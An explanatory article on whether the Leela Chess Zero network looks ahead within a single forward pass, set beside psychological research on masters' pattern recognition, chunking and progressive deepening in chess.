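# Look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network compared with human chess expertise

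## Search, look-ahead and pattern recognition in chess

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program developed by volunteers. Its neural network proposes moves and evaluates positions, and its search explores the proposed moves several turns ahead. With the search switched off, the network still plays strong chess. It then chooses a move after a single run over the position, called a forward pass, which takes the same amount of arithmetic however difficult the position is. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network in this mode contains information about future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on that information.

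Researchers have faced a similar puzzle about strong human players since the 1940s, when the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position. Masters calculate, but they also seem to know where to look before they start. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes how researchers in cognitive science and computing asked closely related questions about choosing a move but studied them in very different ways. Researchers in both traditions can ask whether the way Leela's network handles future moves resembles an expert's intuition, an explicit search, or neither.

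### Why nobody can search chess to the end

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its rules force every game to end. Every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described how one could in principle determine which. One would list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line ended in checkmate or a draw, then work backward from those endings to the current position.

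The trouble is the number of lines. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one turn by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs of turns gives 10¹²⁰. Shannon put the computing time for the first move at more than 10⁹⁰ years, on a machine that gets through a million lines a second. (The division gives something nearer 10¹⁰⁶, which does not help.)

Shannon also considered a dictionary that lists the correct move for every possible position, and estimated that it would need about 10⁴³ entries. Leela's network has around 10⁸ adjustable numbers, far too few to store such a dictionary.

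A player or program therefore has to stop each line early and estimate who stands better. Shannon's rough formula adds up the pieces (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1) and adjusts for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. Such a formula is meaningful only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it would count one side as a queen ahead even though the other is about to recapture.

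### A tree three plies deep

Chess players count one turn by each side as a single move. Programmers count in plies, where a ply is one turn by one side, so a full move is two plies (Hsu, 2013, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*). Jenner and colleagues write "move" where a programmer would write "ply", so their "3rd move" is the third ply, which is the first player's second turn. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, does the same, so the "seven moves ahead" in that paper's abstract would be three and a half moves to a chess player. Shannon's 1950 paper uses "move" as chess players do, so its "three moves" means six plies.

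Here is a made-up position in which White has two candidate moves (moves worth considering now), Black has two replies to each, and White has two answers to each reply. The numbers are estimates of the final positions, measured in pawns, and positive numbers favor White.

| White's first ply | Black's reply | Values after White's two possible answers | White would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3, +1 | +3 |
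| A | A2 | +2, −1 | +2 |
| B | B1 | +9, +4 | +9 |
| B | B2 | −3, −5 | −3 |

The calculation starts at the end. White makes the last choice, so each row is worth its larger number, which stands in the right-hand column. Black chooses between rows and wants the smaller value: A2 after A, and B2 after B. So A is worth +2 and B is worth −3, and White plays A. Written as a formula, with *f* for the estimate of a final position, the value of the starting position is

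max (over White's first ply) of min (over Black's reply) of max (over White's answer) of *f*.

The principal variation is the line in which both sides play their best moves, here A, A2 and the reply worth +2. The highest value in the table, +9, does not affect the result, because Black will avoid it. A player who considers only B1 as the reply to B will choose B and end up the equivalent of a piece down. Shannon's illustration has two plies, with three moves available at each. Black's best replies limit White's options to +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move worth +1.

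With 30 legal moves instead of two, three plies produce about 27,000 final positions. Six plies produce around a billion, which Shannon estimated would take more than 16 minutes per move, even on an optimistically fast machine. He thought the machine would still play weakly, because it would spend most of its time on pointless lines and cut off important ones in the middle of a tactical exchange. He thought it better to follow a few forceful lines deeply and ignore the rest. But a selective search needs a way to tell which moves deserve attention before examining them, and pattern recognition can provide one.

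### What the three terms mean

A puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues is a good example. Black's king is in the corner on h8, and White's queen covers the escape square g8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 for checkmate. The line is three plies long, and the knight sacrifice looks like a blunder if one stops after the second.

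*Look-ahead* means using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. A player who picks a knight move because the rook will then give mate has looked ahead, even without considering any other first move. Interviewed by Filan (2024) in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network but had to settle for something much broader, which is that the network represents moves it is likely to make a little later and uses them to decide what to play now. Representing a future move without using it in the choice would not count as look-ahead. Either of two methods would count. The network might start from the attractive mate and work back to the knight move that prepares it, or start from each candidate move and work out what follows. Jenner told Filan that the experiments do not distinguish between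 the two.

*Search* means examining several lines and comparing their outcomes before choosing. In the table above, a search has to evaluate both A and B.

*Pattern recognition* means finding a move or judging a position by matching the position to stored knowledge. A player who has seen the knight sacrifice before may play it at once because the king is in the corner, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the open file.

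A player can look ahead without searching, or find a good move without looking ahead. In a blog post under the same title as the paper, Jenner (2024) imagines a network that follows one promising line, finds it bad, and falls back on some "safe" move by rule of thumb. In the table, that would be a player who follows B as far as −3 and then plays A without examining it. The player has looked ahead and found the best move, but has not searched, because A never received a value to compare. Another player might play the knight sacrifice from memory without being able to say why it works. That player may be right nearly every time, but go wrong when a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check.

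Strong players combine pattern recognition with calculation, the chess term for deliberately following lines in one's head. Shannon noted that a master remembers hundreds or thousands of standard situations, and that a resemblance to one of them directs calculation towards lines that are likely to work. Jenner, in a reply to a comment on the blog post, doubts that there is a sharp border between pattern recognition and look-ahead. One can memorise the sacrifice for one exact arrangement of pieces, for its mirror image too, or for any mate along an open file. Widening the pattern step by step brings it closer to a general procedure for examining future moves.

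Good moves may not reveal how a player found them. When Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of recent chess studies, they therefore coded pattern recognition, the generation of candidate moves and look-ahead as separate stages, and did not count good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead. That evidence has to come from the process, which researchers can study in people through thinking aloud and similar methods, and in a network through its internal state.

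### Leela's network

The network in these studies is called T82-768x15x24h. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, and each of the network's 15 layers updates all 64 lists. Jenner and colleagues give the network's size as 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give about 95 million for the same network. Neither paper explains the difference, but it doesn't affect any of the arguments about look-ahead.

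Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer and 360 in all. For every square, a head computes a weight for each of the 64 squares and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. One head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. Earlier Leela networks passed information only between neighbouring squares. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) notes that information from h8 therefore needed at least seven steps to affect what the network computed at a1, whereas an attention head can carry it there in one. Leela's heads also receive an extra set of weights computed from the whole board, so a link between distant squares can be strong in an open position and weak in a blocked one.

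The input gives the piece on each square, the castling rights and a few similar facts, always from the perspective of the player to move. It also gives each square a fixed code showing which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move. This code supplies the geometry of chess moves, and the layers have to work out which of those moves matter in the position. The original network also takes in the seven preceding positions. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy to work without this history so that they could alter positions without having to make up earlier ones, and it plays as well as the original. Sandmann and colleagues kept the history for most of their work.

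After the last layer, separate output stages turn the 64 lists into answers. The policy head gives a probability to every legal move. It computes two new lists for each square, one for the square as the start of a move (the source) and one for the square as its destination (the target), and scores a move by combining the two:

score of a move from *s* to *t* = source list of *s* · target list of *t*,

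where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then removes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities that sum to one. For the knight sacrifice, then, the score depends only on the final lists at the knight's starting square and at g6. If the rook's mate on h4 has any influence on the choice, information about it must have travelled from elsewhere on the board to one of those two squares before the layers ran out. Much of the experimental work on Leela exploits this. The value head, by contrast, pools all 64 squares and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. (Sandmann and colleagues mention a third head, which predicts how long the game will last.)

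### The network, the engine and what passes between them

In tournaments, Leela competes as an engine, which consists of the network and a program that runs it many times per move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that the engine is often a close runner-up to Stockfish, which is generally considered the strongest engine. They also report that versions of Leela with a newer transformer beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

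The program around the network is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Sandmann and colleagues describe how it runs. For each move in its tree, the search stores the probability *P* from the policy head, the number of visits *N* so far and the average value *Q* of the positions that those visits reached. At every step it follows the move with the highest

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √(total visits) / (1 + *N*),

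where *c* sets the balance between trusting results and trying something new. Suppose that *c* is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with probability 0.50, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10 scores about 0.21. An unlikely move with probability 0.05, three visits and an average of 0 scores 0.25, so the next visit goes there. Likely moves get most of the attention, and neglected ones get an occasional turn.

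When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once, subtracts the probability of a loss from that of a win, and passes the result back up the line. The sign flips at each ply because what is good for one side is bad for the other. The three-ply table works the same way, except that it takes a strict maximum or minimum where MCTS takes an average. As the strongest replies get more visits, the average moves towards the value that the table's method would give. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits. If the engine may evaluate only one position, it plays the policy head's top move, and this is what is meant by the network playing without search.

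Published work on chess "without search" sometimes includes a second way of playing, in which the program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position and plays the move with the best value. Monroe and colleagues test both methods. The second compares the outcomes of several one-ply lines, so it is a shallow search under the definition above. The experiments on look-ahead concern the policy head and one forward pass.

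The policy head learns from the tree search. In Leela's training, the engine plays games against itself, and for each position the training procedure records how the search divided its visits among the possible moves. If a search of 600 visits gave 450 to one move, the target for that move is 0.75. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy,

−Σ (share of visits for move *m*) × log (network's probability for *m*),

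which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. The T82 network did not generate its own lessons; Jenner and colleagues note that it learned from searches that an earlier model had run. Either way, the training compresses the outcome of many network evaluations, some of them several plies down the tree, into what one forward pass should produce.

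The training targets reflect future moves, so even a pure pattern matcher that learned them well would play moves whose justification lies several plies ahead. Training scores only the final probabilities, so it neither requires the network to do its own search nor rules this out. It is therefore worth examining the inside of the network to see whether it searches.

### Elo ratings

Playing strength is measured in Elo points, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the likely result of a match between them. Monroe and colleagues say ratings range roughly from 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, but caution that the exact numbers vary between groups of players and versions of the Elo system.

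The T82 network's ratings vary widely. Sandmann and colleagues rated it at 2268 in a tournament of their own, where it always played its top move, and at 1367 in another, where it chose moves at random according to its probabilities. On the chess website Lichess it reached 2306 in bullet, the fastest form of the game, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in the slower rapid games. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess account that ran a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, and passed 2600 in blitz and rapid. Sandmann and colleagues had their accounts play the first five moves partly at random, which may explain some of the difference. Jenner and colleagues place the network clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs. A much more precise comparison isn't possible, because a rating from one pool of players is a poor guide to a human player's rating in another.

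### Intuition, explicit search or neither

From the outside, a forward pass looks like intuition, because the network processes the board once and outputs a move. If it is intuition, the network should get from features of the present position to a move without using later moves along the way. An explicit search would leave traces inside the network of several candidate moves, a continuation for each, values for the outcomes, and an operation that compares them. The network's fifteen layers run in a fixed order, which limits how many of these steps can follow one another, though it could in principle examine many lines in parallel.

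The finding of Jenner and colleagues does not fit either picture well. They tested for look-ahead along a single line and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. Human intuition is also hard to separate from look-ahead, because a master who recognises the knight sacrifice at sight may well recall the rook's mate along with it.

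## What players and networks recognise in a position

To study recognition apart from calculation, de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position for only a few seconds (between 2 and 15, according to Gobet and Charness, *Expertise in Chess*, 2006), then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, but scores dropped sharply below master level. When de Groot had players think aloud while choosing a move, he found no comparable gap in how many moves they considered.

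One possible explanation is that strong players simply have good memories. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this by placing the pieces at random on the board.

### Five seconds with a position

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested only three players: a master, a class A player (a good club player) and a beginner. They took positions from published games, using middle games from around move 21, with 24 to 26 pieces left, and endgames with 12 to 15. They made random positions by moving the pieces in real ones to squares chosen by chance. The players saw each position for five seconds, then rebuilt it with no time limit.

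On real middle games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. The gap was smaller on endgames, which have less structure (eight, seven and four). On random positions the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones. A generally better memory would have helped with both real and random positions, so the master's advantage must have come from knowing chess.

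The master's 16 pieces were well short of de Groot's 23. The master complained that some positions were taken from the middle of an exchange and made no sense, so Chase and Simon tested nine more positions without this problem, from a book of puzzles. On these, the master got 81% of the pieces right, the class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master also recognised four of the nine games, each within a second, but remembered those positions hardly better than the other five (83% against 79%).

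Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers groups of pieces, which they called *chunks*. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but one item can be a whole group, just as a reader remembers a familiar word rather than its separate letters. Five chunks of four or five pieces each would cover most of the pieces in a middlegame position.

To find where one chunk ends and the next begins, Chase and Simon also had the same players copy a position that stayed in view. The players glanced at the original, put down a few pieces and glanced again. The gap between pieces put down after a single glance seldom exceeded two seconds, but it averaged about three when a player looked back in between. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

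They then checked whether the groups made sense as chess. For each pair of pieces placed one after the other, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. About 32% of all possible pairs in the real positions have none of these relations. The share was only 3% among pairs placed in a single glance, but 20%, much nearer to chance, among pairs separated by a new glance. Neighbouring pawns where one defends the other make up under 2% of all possible pairs but 23% of those placed in one glance. In the memory task, pairs placed less than two seconds apart gave figures similar to those for a single glance, and pairs placed more than two seconds apart gave figures similar to those for separate glances.

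More than three quarters of the master's 77 chunks, taken from 14 positions, were ordinary patterns of three kinds, namely pawn chains, castled kings with their surroundings, and clusters of pieces of one color. A pawn chain appeared in 47 of the chunks. Some chunks were more abstract. Chase and Simon identified the 18 strongest attacks in these positions, and in 11 of them the master had recalled at least two of the attackers together, usually pieces converging on the enemy king from different parts of the board. The queen, knight and rook in the sacrifice on g6 would form such a group.

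The master recalled larger chunks than the beginner (the first one in a middle game averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4), but also more of them (about eight per position, against five). The difference in number is unexpected if short-term memory has the same capacity in everyone, because stronger players should then recall larger chunks but not more of them.

### How many patterns a master knows

Estimates of how many chunks a master knows come from computer models. In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that rebuilt positions from stored chunks about as well as a class A player. By extrapolating from its performance, they estimated that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Later writers often gave the figure as 50,000.

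The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 2,500 chunks might be enough. In the larger figure, the same arrangement of pawns counts as a new chunk whenever it appears on different squares, whereas Holding assumed that players store the relations between pieces without their location. Researchers tested this by reflecting positions or swapping quarters of the board, which preserves many of the relations but moves them to different squares. Gobet and Charness report that players remembered the altered positions less well, so their patterns must be at least partly specific to the squares. A more recent program, CHREST, needs at least 300,000 chunks to match a grandmaster. All these numbers depend on how the program divides up a position, and nobody has counted the patterns in a player's memory.

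### The storage problem and templates

According to Chase and Simon, a player who looks at a board for five seconds learns no new chunks, because memorising one would take about eight seconds. The player holds a few labels in short-term memory, and each label refers to a chunk learned years ago.

If that is right, a distracting task between seeing a position and rebuilding it should disrupt a master's recall by pushing the labels out of short-term memory. Neil Charness tried this in 1976 and found that recall hardly suffered. Other researchers showed players several boards in succession, which should also overload short-term memory, but the players still remembered them reasonably well. Some of the information must therefore reach long-term memory within seconds. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, calls the assumption that long-term storage is slow the main weakness of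 the chunking theory.

In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Fernand Gobet and Simon revised the theory to deal with this, proposing that chunks a master meets very often grow into larger structures called *templates*. A template has a fixed core and slots that the player can fill in. In a made-up example, the core might be a white king on g1, a rook on f1 and pawns on f2 and g2, with one slot for the position of the h-pawn and another for whatever stands on f3. A master who sees this castled king only has to fill the two slots, which takes seconds, and the result is in long-term memory, where a distraction does less damage. Learning the template itself is as slow as any other learning. Templates also link to plans, typical moves and other templates.

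The theory also predicts that masters should recall positions in much larger blocks than Chase and Simon had found. Gobet and Simon could test this prediction, which matters because fast slots added only to explain fast storage might look like a patch. They tested 26 players, including five masters, on a computer. The players in 1973 had used real pieces, and a hand can only pick up so many at once. After subtracting the time needed to move the mouse, Gobet and Simon found the two-second boundary again. About 80% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with 1% of the gaps between glances.

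The masters' largest chunk in a real position averaged 16.8 pieces, whereas the master in the 1973 study never exceeded seven in the original middle games. A few players rebuilt everything they remembered as a single chunk. The masters and class A players now differed by less than one chunk in the number they used, so the result that had troubled Chase and Simon largely disappeared.

The method can overstate the size of chunks. On random positions, the players' largest chunk averaged 4.6 pieces, yet they got only about three and a half pieces right in total. A quick run of placements must therefore sometimes include guesses or mistakes, so the 16.8 may be somewhat too high as well. Guessing still can't easily explain a difference of that size, since the masters got 92% of the pieces right.

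Some researchers doubt that familiar arrangements fully explain experts' advantage, even with templates. David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that strategic knowledge accounts for part of it. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* illustrates their point with the "bad bishop", a bishop that stands on the same color of square as several pawns. An expert will notice the resemblance between two positions with a bad bishop even if they share no arrangement of pieces.

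### What happened to the random positions

Masters recall random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks reported that they lose their whole advantage. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with viewing times of up to ten seconds. The strongest group beat the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. The difference in most experiments was too small to be statistically significant with groups of that size, but the probability of getting 12 out of 13 by chance is only about 0.002.

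The table gives the average number of pieces placed correctly in the two studies described so far. The 1998 figures are converted from percentages at 25 pieces per position. Gobet and Simon read the 1973 scores for random positions off the original graph.

| Study | Players | Real middle games | Random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon, 1973 | Master | 16 | 2.0 |
| | Class A player | 8 | 2.5 |
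| | Beginner | 4 | 3.0 |
| Gobet and Simon, 1998 | Masters (5) | 23.0 | 4.8 |
| | Experts (9) | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| | Class A players (12) | 8.1 | 3.1 |

Across the 13 experiments, players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Masters also put fewer pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, so better guessing does not seem to be the reason. Gobet and Simon's explanation is that a shuffled board still contains a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, by chance, and a player who knows more chunks will find more of them. Their computer model, which had learned only from real games, also recalled more pieces from random boards as it learned more chunks.

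Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found something similar outside chess. They combined 28 samples with 903 participants, including musicians, programmers and bridge players, and found a correlation of 0.41 between skill and memory for scrambled material. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.29. A modest advantage is to be expected if experts rely partly on small patterns, but it is hard to explain if they take in a position only as a whole, because scrambling destroys the overall structure.

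### Where masters look first

Eye-tracking experiments can come closer to actual play than recall experiments, which test what a player can remember. In one that Gobet and Charness describe, a camera followed players' eyes while they chose a move. A strong International Master had judged which squares mattered in each position, and the experts' first five fixations fell on those squares more often than those of intermediate players. A fixation lasts about a quarter of a second, so the difference appeared in little more than a second. Moderately skilled players calculate about four moves a minute, so there was hardly any time for calculation.

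Experts also take in more of the board at each fixation. They often look at empty squares between pieces. When experimenters hid everything outside a window around the point of gaze, experts needed a larger window than weaker players to perform at their usual level. This difference disappeared on random positions.

Another experiment used a small section of the board on which two pieces might be attacking the king. Telling players which piece to focus on sped up weaker players but did not help experts. The researchers concluded that experts register both attacks at once, while weaker players examine them one at a time.

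Game records may contain signs that strong players group pieces by what they do rather than by how close together they stand. *The geometry of expertise* (2014) compared hundreds of thousands of fast internet games and found that weaker players were more likely to reply with a piece within about 3.5 squares of the opponent's last move and to move the same piece twice in a row. However, strong players also choose better moves, and those may simply be farther away more often. Eye movements are better evidence because they come before the choice of move.

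### From a pattern to a move

Strong players know that when a pawn has no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files, the square directly in front of it is a good place for an enemy knight. According to chunking theory, recognising this arrangement of pawns brings to mind everything the player has stored with it, including the knight's best square, the usual plans and a rough judgement of who stands better, so the player has a candidate move before calculating anything.

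Holding objected that most of the chunks in the 1973 study consist of pawns, and that pawn structures suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that players have written whole books on which moves suit which pawn structure. They accepted more of the complaint that groups of five or six pieces are too small to be informative, and the larger templates partly address it.

Holding's experiment with Robert Reynolds is harder to dismiss. They gave semi-random positions to players rated from 1000 to 2200. The stronger players did not remember these positions any better, but they found better moves in them. This challenges the theory that players find good moves by recognising familiar patterns. Gobet and Simon answer that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while calculating, so a board without familiar groups of pieces may lead to one that has them a few plies later.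 This is plausible, and Chase and Simon had already proposed it in 1973, but it means that memory for the starting position is no longer strong evidence for or against the theory.

The link from pattern to move is thus less well established than the patterns themselves. Think-aloud reports provide little evidence for this link, because masters describe the type of opening or the main plans but almost never mention the clusters of pieces that turn up in recall experiments. Gobet and de Groot suggested that the clusters may be too obvious to mention, or that players have no words for them.

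### Human concepts inside networks

Researchers usually study what a network recognises with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the numbers inside the network. If a probe can use those numbers to predict whether a position contains a well-placed knight, for example, the network has computed something that correlates with well-placed knights.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed Google DeepMind's AlphaZero for a broad range of human concepts at different layers and stages of training, and found many of them. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or chess books, so it must have arrived at these concepts because they are useful for playing well.

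Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether a network still recognises such concepts in unfamiliar positions. Their network is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. Unlike Leela's, it reads the position as a string of text, so its tokens are characters rather than the 64 squares.

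The study used six concepts: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, control of the center, pawn play in the center, pawn advances on the kingside, and pawn advances on the queenside. Labelled positions from ordinary chess came from a published test collection. The unfamiliar positions came from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game so that memorised openings are of no use. Players rated above 2200 selected and labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

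The simplest probes look for a direction in the network's internal state. If *r* is the list of 1,024 numbers that the network holds at some layer, the probe is another list *v* of the same length, chosen so that

*v* · *r* (position with the concept) > *v* · *r* (position without it)

for as many positions as possible. The best of the three types of probe also had to make do with as few nonzero entries in *v* as possible.

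On ordinary positions, these probes were right 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the concept. Lomasov and colleagues then tested them on Chess960 without retraining, and accuracy fell to between 71% and 77%. It fell most for knight outposts, from 84% to 72%, and only four points for control of the center. The abstract puts the drop at 10 to 20%, but the paper's results for the three types of probe show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points.

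Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion that the network has memorised configurations and does not understand the concepts behind them goes further than the evidence supports. The probe is still right three times out of four on the new positions, so something it detects carries over to them. Chess masters would also do badly by this standard, since their recall gets worse when a position is merely reflected. They too could be said to have memorised configurations, but few people would say that they do not understand centre control.

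The probes did even worse on some concepts when Lomasov and colleagues trained them on Chess960 positions alone. They suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler possibility is that 240 examples were too few to train the probes well.

The second main result is that probe accuracy fell in the later layers. For most concepts it was 70 to 85% in layers 2 to 5, where the probes worked best, and by layer 15 it had generally fallen to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift from human to "alien" thinking. The drop could also occur because the last layers have to produce a move, and the network may no longer need to keep a concept such as center control in an easily readable form once it has used it. Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether a concept influenced the move. A concept that a probe can't detect at layer 15 may have affected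 the choice at layer 5, and information that a probe can detect may have no effect on the output. To test for influence, researchers have to change the network's internal state and see whether the move changes, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

Probes of this kind can only find concepts for which people already have labelled examples. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players might not know. They extracted directions from its internal state, kept those that another network could learn from and that seemed new compared with human games, and collected positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on further examples. Four players are too few to measure how well such teaching works, but their improvement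 suggests that people can learn some of the unfamiliar concepts found in AlphaZero.

### Chunks and network features

A direction that a probe finds in a network, usually called a *feature*, resembles a chunk in several ways. Both are learned from experience rather than from rules written down by a teacher. A master can recognise a chunk within about a second, and a network computes a feature within a single forward pass. Chunks and features also both depend on how pieces relate across the board. Experts seem to register two attacks on a king at the same moment, and Leela's attention heads likewise connect many pairs of squares at once.

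Researchers found chunks in players and concepts in the network by very different methods. Chase and Simon used the player's pauses to group the pieces and only afterwards asked what the groups meant. Lomasov and colleagues began with six concepts from chess teaching and tested whether the network's states could be sorted by them. A concept such as "center control" is closer to what a master would say in a lecture than to a chunk such as a castled king with three pawns. It is quite possible that the network also has features that match chunks in the strict sense, but Lomasov and colleagues did not look for them.

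Human recognition is also limited by how few units a player can hold in mind at once. In the 26-player study, people rebuilt real positions from about four units on average, counting both chunks and single pieces. Large chunks are valuable because people can hold so few. Leela's network has a limited number of layers, but no comparable limit on how much of the board it can represent at once. It keeps a full list of numbers for every square from the first layer to the last, so it does not have to drop one part of the board to attend to another. It does not need to compress a castled king into a single label, although training might lead it to do so anyway.

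Simon and Chase estimated that mastery takes about 10,000 hours of practice. At eight seconds per chunk, learning the 300,000 chunks in CHREST would take some 670 hours, which leaves plenty of time for forgetting and repetition. A person who spent all 10,000 hours playing one game an hour would finish 10,000 games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million in training. With that much experience, a network could learn patterns too rare for any human player to have seen twice.

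## How players work through a position: progressive deepening

Recognising a pattern can give a player a promising move, but the move may not work. To find out how players get from a first idea to a decision, de Groot asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He held the sessions between 1938 and 1943 and published the results in Dutch in 1946. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1965; second edition 1978) describes the sessions in English and includes 35 of the transcripts, which psychologists call protocols.

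### The players and the positions

De Groot played international chess and had access to some of the best players in the world. Six grandmasters took part, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, along with four masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten club players of varying strength. Some sessions took place in Dutch hotels, others on the ships that carried players to and from a tournament in Buenos Aires in 1939.

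De Groot set up an unfamiliar position from a real game and sat across the board like an opponent. He asked the players to choose a move as they would in a tournament and to "voice everything that comes into your head regardless of its correctness". He had no tape recorder, so he wrote everything down. If a player went quiet for long, he asked what they were thinking. The session ended only when the player moved a piece, because several players announced a move and then went on thinking.

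Nineteen players worked on position A, which came from one of de Groot's own games. White can win by capturing a knight on d5 with a bishop (Bxd5 in chess notation, where x means "takes"). Black can take back in three ways:

- If the other knight takes back, White's knight captures it and attacks the queen. Black has to recapture, and White wins the bishop on e7.
- If the bishop takes back, a series of exchanges ends with a white knight on d7 attacking the queen and a rook at once, which wins a rook for a knight.
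- If the pawn takes back, Black loses nothing immediately, but the pawn now blocks Black's own bishop, and the knight on f6 can't safely move.

De Groot thought the weaker players struggled mainly because it seldom occurred to them to give up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, not because these lines were deep.

### From speech to episodes

To compare the protocols, de Groot reduced each one to a sequence of candidate moves. He counted a fresh start, which Gobet calls an episode, when the player went back to the position on the board and began again. A new candidate always begins a new episode. Returning to the same candidate begins one only if the player seems to see the problem differently, which may show in a pause, a general remark or a new judgement of the position. Otherwise the player may just be going through the opponent's replies one by one.

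Suppose that a player examines moves in the order X, X, Y, X. The second X is an *immediate* return. The last one is *non-immediate*, because the player has looked at Y in between. If a run is an unbroken series of episodes on the same move, then

immediate returns = episodes − runs,

non-immediate returns = runs − different candidates.

In the example, there are four episodes, three runs and two candidates, so there is one return of each kind.

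Gobet also counted the positions a player reached and drew each protocol as a graph with one row per episode. This count measures how much the player calculated, and the episodes show how the player divided up the calculation.

De Groot's players spent about 15 minutes on a position on average. Across 46 protocols, they averaged roughly nine episodes but only four or five different candidate moves, so nearly half of the episodes were returns to a move they had already examined. Immediate returns appear in 40 of the protocols and non-immediate ones in 29.

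### From orientation to proof

De Groot divided the longer protocols into four phases. His main example is the Dutch master Nico Cortlever, who had to find a move for Black in position B, an endgame where Black can attack the white king or try to stop White's pawns.

During *orientation*, the player surveys the position. Cortlever counted the pawns, called the position difficult but pleasant, and mentioned both plans. This phase lasted about three minutes on average, but it is partly a product of the experiment, since in a real game players have already watched the position develop. De Groot therefore asked for two moves in position B. Before the second one, Cortlever's orientation was little more than "Let's have a look".

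During *exploration*, the player tries out short lines and drops a candidate move as soon as one line looks bad. Cortlever considered moving a rook to b8 but worried that White's rook would come to e7. A little later he noticed that he could then take the pawn on b2, so White would have to protect that pawn before moving the rook.

During *investigation*, the player considers fewer ideas but follows each one further. Cortlever now combined the rook move with a pawn advance on the other side of the board, where the rook could join an attack on the king, and said, "Maybe not so crazy."

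In the final phase, *proof*, players try to convince themselves that their favourite move holds up against the opponent's replies and that the other moves are no better. Cortlever tried a different defence for White and a different order of moves for himself. He then dismissed a bishop move as slow and a pawn move as nonsense, and played the rook to b8.

Players usually stop well before they have checked everything that matters. In a later session in 1961, the American master Raymond Weinstein spent less than three minutes on position A before playing the winning capture, though he said, "I don't see it all."

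The boundaries between phases are partly a matter of judgement. De Groot admitted that he could not always say exactly where the first phase ended, and he relied largely on his own reading of the protocols. The four phases roughly describe long deliberations, and short ones may skip most of them.

### Coming back with a sharper question

*Progressive deepening* is de Groot's name for the way players examine the same move several times, searching further ahead or more widely each time. The player starts with a candidate move and one natural line. If the result is good, the player asks what else the opponent could do, and if it is bad, the player looks for an improvement within the line and then for another candidate. If the alternatives also disappoint, the player often returns to the move that came closest to the result they wanted.

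Players usually demand more evidence as they work through a position. Early on, one unfavourable line is enough to put a move aside, but near the end they want an answer to every important reply. De Groot thought that this rising standard of evidence produced progressive deepening.

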